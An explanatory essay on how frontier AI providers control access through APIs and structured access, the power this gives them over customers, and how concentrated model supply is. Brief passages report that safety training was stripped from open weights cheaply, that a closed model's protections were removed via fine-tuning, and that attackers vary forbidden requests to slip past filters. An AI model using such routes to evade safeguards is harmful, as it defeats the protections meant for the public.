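# Private API Providers, the Concentration of Power, and State Control of Frontier AI

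## How a provider controls a model it does not hand over

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, mostly sell them as online services. A customer sends text to the computers of the company, or provider, and gets text back, but the model stays on those computers. The provider therefore decides who may use the model, for what purposes and with which safeguards. Critics object that this gives too much power to a few private companies. Defenders reply that when a known company controls access, governments have someone to regulate.

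### Weights, requests and copies

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model gave useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

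The same assessment arranges the ways a developer can share a model on a scale. At one end, the developer keeps the model entirely to itself. Next come hosted applications such as chatbots, and then access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. After these come open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models open source, but the term is loose because most of their developers withhold the training code and data.

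A single scale of access leaves out some of a provider's choices. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, describe access by what part of the model a developer shares, the style of access (querying, inspecting, fine-tuning) and who gets it. For example, a company can sell answers to the public and let a government institute examine the same model far more closely.

To use an API, a customer's program sends the provider's servers a message and a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The provider's software checks the key and may filter the message. The servers then use the model's weights to compute a reply, which may also be filtered, and send it back. The customer never receives the weights. Because every request passes through machines the provider controls, the provider can record it, refuse it, or send it to a different model.

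*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can still do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy, which runs on the holder's own hardware and sends no data back to the developer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already saved. If the developer publishes a repaired version, people who have the flawed one don't have to install it.

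Anyone with a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an old Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Developers have since tried to make open weights harder to tamper with. OpenAI reported that even adversarially fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it remains uncertain how well techniques to prevent tampering work against real attackers.

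Hosting a model does not make it safe. Attackers still get past the safeguards of AI systems at a high rate, and one team whose work Toh and Jain discuss removed a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning API. But hosting gives the provider a chance to notice the attack, close the account and fix the weakness for all users at once. These controls depend on keeping the weights secret. No weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and a thief would have the most capable models without any of the provider's controls.

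### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named this way of releasing models "structured access" and developed a theory of it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up through technical and often bureaucratic means. The arrangement must prevent harmful use, intended or not, and stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

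Developers can build controls on use into the software or into the procedure through which people get access. Software controls include training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, or adding a second program that filters its output. In Shevlane's example, a developer does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove all medical text from the training data, but it is simpler to vet users and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients with the model.

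Neither form of control is much use if the user can rebuild the model without it, so the developer also controls modification and reproduction. It withholds the weights and the training code, defends its servers against theft, and caps the number of queries so that nobody can collect enough output to train an imitation. It can still allow some changes, such as approved fine-tuning, without handing over the weights.

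Shevlane's argument for this approach is that software is both information and a tool. People can read and copy a file of weights, and they can also run it on the right computer. A developer who shares the file cannot limit it to good uses. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either got no text at all or found a substitute for the missing code and could use the model without restriction. Letting people use the model while keeping the weights private avoids this dilemma, because the developer can allow some uses and block others.

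In principle, a developer can use licence keys or encrypted weights to apply the same controls to software on a user's own device. This may be the only option for a self-driving car, which may lose its internet connection. Shevlane calls controlling software on the device an uphill struggle. He treats the cloud service as the standard case because it lets the developer watch how people use the model and change the rules later.

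His main example was GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. The company had eventually released its predecessor, GPT-2, for public download. In June 2020, it instead offered GPT-3 through an API, in a private trial for approved customers, and gave three reasons for not publishing the model (OpenAI, 2020). Sales would pay for research, models of that size were too expensive for most small firms to run themselves, and an API would let the company respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to have harmful applications. Keeping the model private therefore protected OpenAI's product as well as the public.

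OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its builder would deal with misuse. It considered a tool that let anyone generate unlimited text from arbitrary prompts riskier than one with a narrow task and a human checking the output. It cut off uses such as harassment and spam. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access to the API, and it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its own products (OpenAI, 2020). Shevlane pointed out in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that OpenAI alone decided which applications to permit. He suggested that a neutral third party could make these decisions instead, and that governments might eventually regulate them.

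### One request in 2026

Six years later, providers have added many layers to that arrangement. Suppose a security engineer at a bank in Chile wants a model's help finding out whether attackers could exploit a flaw in the bank's login software.

She first needs an account, and whether she can get one depends partly on where she lives. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) restates a term of service that bars customers in certain regions for legal, regulatory and security reasons. The provider may then ask her to prove her identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that the company applies to a few kinds of use. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds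 the images.

The bank's engineer also accepts terms of use. For security work, OpenAI requires customers to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and she does so. A contract term does not prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the provider grounds to close the account later.

Her request then goes through safety classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of misuse during the exchange. These filters largely account for the difference between the model Anthropic offers to everyone and the one it restricts to a few. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable as generally available and Mythos as open to approved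 partners only. The company kept the same split for version 5.2 of both models in November.

Filters make mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was at first enough to get a user downgraded to a weaker model. The same article says Anthropic planned to lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at building rival frontier models, without telling the user, but gave up the plan within about a day of announcing it. After an outcry, the company told Fortune (2026) that such requests would visibly fall back to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. API customers would have had trouble telling a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one, so what they know about these controls depends a good deal on what the provider chooses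 to disclose.

The engineer's request about exploiting a flaw may well fail at this stage, but she can then apply for a tier for trusted users. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, ordinary customers get standard safeguards, while approved customers in the Blue and Red tiers meet fewer refusals. As of November 2026, Blue was enough for this on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red, for which only organisations can apply. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, required a further approval on top of Red. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI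 states that no contract or purchase guarantees access. The programme is open only in some regions.

Providers draw these lines themselves, and in different places for similar risks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools, while Anthropic was giving an early version of Mythos to about 40 organisations.

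Once the engineer gets an answer, the provider keeps a record of it. For its most capable models, Anthropic retains prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, even for business customers who had previously arranged for no retention. It has since offered eligible customers a temporary exception. Anthropic says it keeps these records because some misuse shows only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and a filter that checks each request separately may miss the pattern. Automated systems review the records, and staff can read them only through a controlled path that logs every access. When its classifiers flag a chat or session as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

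The last layer is suspension. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations, and its own safeguards team considers the appeal. Users can also lose access without misusing anything. OpenAI withdrew Daybreak Blue from some individuals after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise approval. A provider can also retire a model for everyone. OpenAI has announced that it will remove one of its older cybersecurity models from the API on 1 February 2027.

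### The parties and the two questions

The engineer's request involves more parties than the bank and the provider. If she reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that company is the cloud host. Anthropic's policies still apply on these platforms, but on Amazon's and Google's the host keeps the retained data. If the bank builds a chatbot on the model, the bank becomes an application builder, and a customer who uses the chatbot is an end user. The provider's rules affect end users even if they have never dealt with the provider. For example, a bank with Daybreak access may not extend that access to its customers.

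The United States and Chile also have an interest. The United States is the home state of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its law binds them directly. Chile is a dependent state, meaning that its people and firms use frontier models but it hosts no frontier developer.

Control through an API raises two questions. The first is whether it concentrates power, and in whose hands. The second is whether it makes AI more governable, meaning open to effective public decision, and by which states. Shevlane touched on both when he wrote that structured access gives control to the developer "or those regulating the developer". An answer to one does not settle the other. A provider might hold great power over its customers and still have to obey an order from Washington. Power would then be concentrated, and the model would be governable by the provider's home state but perhaps not by Chile. If the same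 model were free to download, the provider would lose its power over users, and both governments would lose the company through which they might have acted. A model is governable in this sense even if the state that can effectively decide how people use it decides unlawfully, undemocratically or badly.

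## The objection that API control gives providers too much power

An engineer at a bank in Chile depends on her API provider in five ways. The provider can refuse or close her account, limit which systems she may test, read her requests, and set the price. If it also sells security software, it can run that software on a better model than the one it offers her bank. Critics call all of these abilities power, but they have different causes, so answering a complaint about one may not resolve the others.

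### Five kinds of power and a distinction from law

The powers to exclude and to observe come from keeping the model on the provider's own servers. The power to set rules for other people's conduct builds on the power to exclude, because a customer that fears losing access will change how it behaves. That customer may also have to pass the rules on to its own customers. Power over prices depends on how many other companies sell a comparable model. A provider can favour its own products only if it sells products built on the model as well as the model itself. Several do, including Anthropic, with its coding tool Claude Code, and OpenAI, with Codex. Both have also supplied models to independent firms whose coding tools compete with these.

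Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar of the early twentieth century, distinguished freedoms from powers, which people often confuse when they talk about rights. Someone has a freedom to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a power if she can, by her own act, change what someone else may or must do. A landowner uses a freedom when she walks across her field, and a power when she gives a neighbour permission to cross it or withdraws that permission.

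Shevlane applied this distinction between freedom and power to AI. People who download a model's weights are free to use the model as they like, but have no power over how anyone else uses it. A provider with an API has both freedom and power. It can withdraw a customer's permission to use the model by closing their account, or change what all its customers may do by rewriting its terms.

Shevlane says that structured access gives developers this power "de facto", a useful qualification because only some of their control is a legal power. A company that cancels a contract uses a power in Hohfeld's strict sense, since it changes the other side's legal position. When a filter blocks a question, the user gets no answer, but nobody's legal position changes. The two may feel much the same to the customer. However, a court can ask whether the contract allowed a cancellation, while a customer whose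 question is blocked has probably agreed to the filtering in advance.

One common worry is about what an AI company could do with its own model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had very powerful ways to exploit software flaws nobody else knew about. This worry would be just as serious if Anthropic had no customers, so it counts against building such models rather than against offering them through an API.

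### The objection in five steps

Shevlane raised the objection against his own proposal. He called it an obvious criticism of structured access that "it centralizes power in the hands of AI developers". Developers might make the wrong decisions about who gets which capability, especially when they earn money from selling access, and they might not have to answer to anyone for how they decide. Set out in full, the argument runs:

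1. Access to frontier models matters to people and firms outside the companies that build them.
2. Each provider decides alone who may use its models and on what terms.
3. People whom a provider refuses, or whose terms it changes, have no good substitute.
4. The provider does not have to answer for these decisions to the people they affect.
5. Providers therefore hold unaccountable power over others.

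The argument depends on the claim about substitutes, because a shop that turns a customer away has little power over him if there is an equally good one next door.

Not everyone who raises this objection thinks badly of the companies. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that Anthropic is making "unilateral decisions" about which parts of the world's critical infrastructure get defended first, but it grants that the company appears to be trying to act responsibly. If Anthropic misses a flaw in hospital or power grid software, the harm falls on people who had no say in those decisions. Platformer also says that one effect of Anthropic's approach is to centralise power, and connects this with the near-absence of regulation.

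Kembery and colleagues treat centralised power as one of several ways to get access wrong, alongside releasing too much. In their example, if only some groups are allowed to fine-tune a model, it may serve speakers of languages with little training data badly.

### Four decisions

Anthropic had already barred customers in China and some other countries, but companies based there could still use its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, it extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the organisation operates. Its main reason was that governments such as China's can legally compel these companies to share data or work with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also said that the companies might use Claude's outputs to train their own models and compete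 with technology companies in the United States and allied countries.

The company made this decision itself, through its terms of service. The notice mentions no appeal or exemption, and a firm can't regain access through good conduct because the test is ownership. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described it as the first time a major US AI firm had publicly barred customers because of foreign ownership, and put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions. A company that gives up sales on that scale is probably sincere about security. But Anthropic was also making something close to foreign policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technological sanctions on China.

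Three months earlier, Anthropic had restricted a customer for openly commercial reasons. Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. In June 2025, days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all the capacity it sold Windsurf for three Claude models. In *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said it had received less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay. The statement carries the name of Cognition, which later bought Windsurf. Windsurf removed the models for free and trial users unless they used their own key, which meant opening an account with Anthropic and paying it directly. All users needed their own key for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

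Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, later confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason for the decision, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf also competes with Claude Code, according to the article. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) describes the move as striking because the takeover was unconfirmed and Windsurf was, as far as the public knew, still independent.

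Neither side mentioned any way for Windsurf to appeal. Windsurf complained publicly and looked for capacity elsewhere. OpenAI did not buy the firm in the end, and by 16 July all paying Windsurf users could choose Claude Sonnet 4 without their own API key.

OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for deciding to stop supplying Cursor, another coding tool, which had used its models for nearly four years. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end the contract. It proposed a cutoff date of 12 November and said it would supply no future models, including Astra. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after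 Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted Cursor for a coding agent that could compete with Codex and Claude Code. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argued that the withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Musk had also sued OpenAI, and lost in May. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these influenced OpenAI's decision.

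OpenAI's notice offered no appeal, but SpaceX was large enough to bargain. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the November deadline when it arrived and that the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained access to Astra. OpenAI says the agreement also contains stronger protections on how others may use its models and their outputs. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Reuters, 2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI's threat to exclude a rival led to new rules for the rival's conduct, and the first kind of power often turns into the second in this way.

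The last decision is who gets a dangerous model first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it restricted access for safety reasons, since attackers could use the model as readily as defenders.

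Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. Its documentation, as quoted by the AI vendor WaveSpeed, called access "invitation-only", with no way to sign up independently, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that June. It said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members a major attack might affect more than 100 million people. The announcement offered no way to contest being left out.

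Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It had offered them to about 200 organisations. Its choice also affected competition among security firms, because those outside the project had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks without the tool those two companies had.

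The Mythos models also illustrate the remaining kinds of power. When a company uses them to search its own code for unknown flaws, it produces records that would be valuable to an attacker, and Anthropic's retention rule covers those records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a system the company is preparing that would run the automated monitoring on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic would then hold less of its customers' data but would still monitor what they do.

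Prices have fallen by about two-thirds. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent and $125 per million received. Mythos 5.2, released in November, starts at $8 per million sent and $40 per million received. A seller that could charge whatever it liked would have little reason to cut prices this much, although cheaper computing may explain some of the fall.

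Anthropic looks worse on the question of whether it favours its own products. It sells Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs and now runs on Mythos 5.2. A rival maker of scanning software needs Anthropic's approval to use the same model. The difference may be justified, because a product limited to those tasks is easier to offer safely than open access to the model. But Anthropic, which decides whether the rival is safe enough to use the model, also benefits from refusing.

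### What contracts, rivals and safety can answer

One reply is that access matters less than critics suppose. Windsurf itself wrote that its value lay in the product built around the models. In security, people can benefit from a model they never use. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which countless programs use to handle video. The maintainers fixed both, which protects everyone who installs the repaired versions. Anthropic also says the bottleneck is now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. These points make exclusion less harmful, but a hospital running old software that no member maintains still benefits little.

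Defenders can answer the complaint that providers decide alone by saying that every business chooses its customers. In Hohfeld's terms, a provider that declines to sell is only exercising a freedom, since it has no general duty to supply anyone. This is a fairly good defence of the Windsurf decision. Anthropic had no obvious duty to support a product it expected OpenAI to own. It also had too little computing capacity to serve everyone, so it had to refuse some customers, and the shortage persisted. Almost a year later, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* reported that the company had struggled with capacity for months, having planned for tenfold growth and seen roughly eightyfold.

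But freedom of contract does not show that refusals are harmless. If a buyer needs the service and cannot get it elsewhere, the seller's freedom to refuse gives it power over the buyer's behavior. The reply also works best where both sides can bargain. Cursor's contract gave it eleven weeks, while Windsurf got less than one. OpenAI writes custom contracts for large partners such as SpaceX, but the engineer in Chile must accept the standard terms or go without. Large companies may also have something the provider needs. Anthropic banned xAI's developers from Claude in January 2026, and by May it was renting a large part of xAI's computing capacity.

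In the case of the two coding tools, the best reply is that they could turn to rival providers. Windsurf offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a reduced rate and called it a strong alternative. Cursor's users could have kept OpenAI's models by bringing their own keys and paying standard prices. Losing a supplier at short notice was disruptive, but neither product depended on one provider to survive. However, the alternative suppliers are often competitors too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all sell coding agents, so an independent tool that loses one supplier may have to turn to another with the same motive to cut it off.

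Competition was a weaker answer for organisations without access to Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months. OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber by November, so Anthropic's lead was temporary, but a model available in November would not have helped an organisation that was attacked in May. Rivals also screen their customers, and a researcher who lacks the documents for one company's identity check may well fail another's. A refused customer's chance of finding an equally capable model elsewhere depends on how many companies can build one and how much they differ in whom they accept.

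Safety is a good reason to keep some capabilities from some people. Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. The Schneier on Security post accepts that holding the model back was a sign of seriousness. A provider can also protect people from those with more power, for instance by refusing to serve a government that wants AI for political repression. These are reasons for someone to screen users, but they do not show that the company selling the model should do it.

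These replies barely address accountability. The providers explained all four decisions publicly, though in Windsurf's case only afterwards. Having to explain a decision can restrain a company, as it did with Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken certain answers. But the providers offered no appeal to anyone other than themselves in any of the four cases. OpenAI wrote that its Cursor decision most affected the developers who relied on its models there, and those developers were not parties to the contract.

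Shevlane largely accepts this objection to current practice but denies that API control has to work this way. Governments could restrict access much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He doubts that publishing the weights would solve the problem, because users would be free to use the model as they liked but would have no say in how others used it. Kembery and colleagues more modestly ask companies to publish their criteria for widening, narrowing and withholding access.

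Anthropic has moved some way towards this. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like it. Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), instead of waiting for an invitation. Glasswing's members are moving into the same programme. An organisation that Anthropic overlooked in April can now apply, but Anthropic still decides whether to give it access.

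## How concentrated the supply of frontier models is

The objection to API control depends on the claim that a refused customer has no good substitute. That claim could refer to concentration, dominance or dependence. A market is concentrated when few firms supply it. A firm is dominant when its rivals cannot stop it from raising prices or worsening its terms. A customer is dependent when leaving its supplier would be slow or expensive. If a town has two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, its petrol market is concentrated, but neither station is dominant and no driver depends on either. A firm that has kept its accounts in one program for ten years may depend on that program even if fifty others are on sale.

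### Few suppliers and a changing leader

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight companies had reached the following scores with models released by 2 August 2026, according to Epoch AI:

| Company | Best-scoring model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
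| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | July 2026 | 154.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 |

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the record a company must be to count as one. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were within one point of the record, but all eight companies were within nine. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so nine points is a little under eight months of progress. Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have since come out.

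The leading model changes often, but it has usually been one of OpenAI's. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but this includes cases where a company overtook its own model. In Epoch AI's later data, OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leading models, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. First place passed from one company to another only nine times, and OpenAI held it for about four-fifths of the period.

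That is a strong position, but probably not dominance, because rivals caught up quickly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost six points more than Anthropic's best model on the index, a lead equal to about five months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic took first place 47 days later. A company that expects to lose its lead within weeks has little power to exploit its customers.

These rankings are inexact. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and recalculates old scores as new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in one version of the data and slightly behind in a later one. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. The index has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, so it can't show how far ahead the most restricted models were.

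The economist DeLong goes further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, arguing that if the top model's lead over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all and models are becoming a commodity. But the index has no natural zero, so percentages of it are hard to interpret. Six per cent of 160 points is nearly ten points, or about eight months of progress. That is a long time for someone defending a network, though it may hardly matter to someone drafting letters.

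### Cheaper models and a more expensive frontier

Closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, according to research from MIT and Georgia Tech cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), so they earn roughly six times as much per unit of use as open models. The Brookings commentary attributes this to lock-in, since applications come to rely on features that only one provider offers. Some buyers may also prefer closed models because they are better. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The revenue figures combine all closed providers, so they don't show whether any one company dominates.

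Customers who can wait pay much less than those who need the newest model. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls ninefold each year, the slowest of the estimates available to them. At that rate, a task that costs $900 this year would cost $100 next year.

Training a model of a given ability also takes less computation over time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computation, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

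The cost of setting a new record, by contrast, has risen. Developers of the largest models increased the computation they used for training about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, while hardware improved only about 1.4-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues infer that spending on computation grew about 3.6-fold a year. As a result, only a few suppliers offer the best current performance, though many sell last year's best cheaply.

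### Why so few companies can keep up

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $500 million, a company with ten million customers must recover $50 from each, while a company with one million must recover $500. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. Rapid turnover among the leading models probably adds to this advantage. If a model is likely to lose first place within two months, its developer has to pay for a successor before the model has earned back its cost. Few companies can raise that much money repeatedly.

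Money alone doesn't guarantee success. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that xAI used more than seven times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower.

Developers also need computing power, which they may be unable to buy at any reasonable price. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, draws on internal documents that the agency obtained from cloud companies. In 2023, one of those companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity and could not commit to long contracts. The documents are old, but Anthropic's shortage of capacity in 2026 suggests that the problem has lasted.

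The study covered three partnerships. According to public reports and company statements, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The developers promised to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services. For example, Anthropic reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. In return for investing, the cloud companies got shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and, in some cases, a say in their decisions or exclusive terms.

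Leaving a cloud company is slow as well as expensive. Software written for one type of chip may need rewriting for another. At the time of the study, Nvidia's CUDA software worked only with Nvidia chips, and Amazon and Google offered their own AI chips only through their own clouds. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. Changes in OpenAI's public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

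The cloud companies also learn from their partners. The FTC notes that all three build their own models. At least one could see how many customers its partner had, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Hosting also lets them see which models their cloud customers use most, and they can build similar ones. A developer with many users also learns where its model fails and what people will pay for, information that a newcomer lacks.

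Skilled researchers are also scarce. In 2024, the heads of the AI start-ups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept left for Microsoft, Google and Amazon respectively.

These arrangements may have created competition as well as limiting it. Without money and chips from Amazon and Google, Anthropic might never have become a serious rival to OpenAI. But a developer that avoids depending on its rivals this way still depends on a cloud company. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2026) makes the related point that if Britain gets the AI champions it hopes for, such a firm might behave just like OpenAI or Meta, or a larger company might buy it, as Google bought DeepMind.

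### Whether the advantage of size will last

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the advantage of a large budget will eventually shrink, because each increase in computing power improves a model less than the one before. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on computation with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Better chips and algorithms together make each dollar about 3.9 times as effective every year for both developers, so the second developer's effective computation grows about 14-fold a year.

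They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After t years, the gap between the two developers is

A(3.9^t × C)^(−0.155) − A(14^t × C)^(−0.155)

where C is the computation that $1,000 bought at the start and A is a constant. Both terms fall towards zero, but the large developer's falls faster at first, so the gap grows and then shrinks. With these numbers, the gap peaks after a little over three years. By year ten, the large developer is spending more than $300 million a year and the small one still $1,000, but the gap is less than half what it was at its peak.

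The result depends heavily on the assumption that both developers train their models to predict the same human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure what happens when models learn from data they generate themselves or from trial and error, as many now do. They also warn that loss may be a poor guide when models compete directly. For example, a defender whose model is only slightly worse than an attacker's may still miss a critical flaw.

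Their data give mixed support to the theory. The best model sold for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has been catching up with the best model at any price. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, but they call that evidence inconclusive.

### What competition authorities have found

The FTC report, written by staff rather than commissioners, identifies risks but does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Staff wrote that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power, make it harder for partners to change cloud providers and give the cloud companies information their rivals lack. They relied on documents from five companies up to September 2024 and said that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from others in the market.

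Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was firmer in the FTC's announcement, saying that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key resources. Another commissioner, Andrew Ferguson, disagreed with part of the report and emphasised what AI could do for innovation and productivity (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). He became chairman that same month.

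Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same three partnerships and decided between September 2024 and March 2025 that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules. The decisions were about whether it could review the deals as mergers, so they did not establish that the deals were harmless.

In 2026, the FTC opened another investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but into risks to consumers rather than the cloud partnerships (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reported in December that American and European regulators were also investigating the risk of monopolies in key parts of the AI industry.

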